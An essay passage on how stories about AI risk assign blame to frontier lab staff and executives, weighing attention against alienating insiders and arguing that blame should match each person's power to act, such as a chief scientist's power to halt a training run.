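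There may be a lot of such readers. Jasmine Wang, another of the three, guessed that 8–10% of all frontier lab employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the autumn. If stories make working at a lab so shameful that these people leave, their replacements may be less likely to believe a warning or insist on acting on it. Someone who thinks the labs should close might not mind, because a company that can't hire good people will slow down. So whether driving staff away helps depends partly on how easily a lab can replace them with people who worry less.

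Portraying executives as villains also makes the story easier to dismiss. A chief executive who reads that OpenBrain's CEO "feigns neutrality" may know he has never feigned anything and conclude that the story is about somebody else. He would be more likely to recognise himself in the sincere but biased CEO that the experiments point to.

However, blame gets attention. Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that lawmakers and others outside the field noticed his resignation. A careful explanation of how competition distorts judgement might have gone unnoticed. But an accusation that persuades a senator may annoy the engineer who would have to raise the alarm, so a writer can't always satisfy both.

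Blaming only the system lets every executive say that anyone else in the job would have done the same under the pressure of the race. The access given to embedded evaluators is a reason to doubt this. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing in the same race and made similar promises in the same month, but METR has much broader access at Anthropic than any of the four groups has at OpenAI. OpenAI was facing more legal trouble, which may have made its lawyers cautious. Even so, competition doesn't fully explain the difference, and people at each company had to decide what to offer.

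It would be fairer to blame people according to what they could have done. An engineer who can only write a memo has done most of what her job allows once she has written it and made sure her managers have read it. Under OpenAI's new guidelines, a chief scientist can stop a training run on his own. If he reads the dissenting report, lets the run continue and it ends badly, he can't say the others would have outvoted him.
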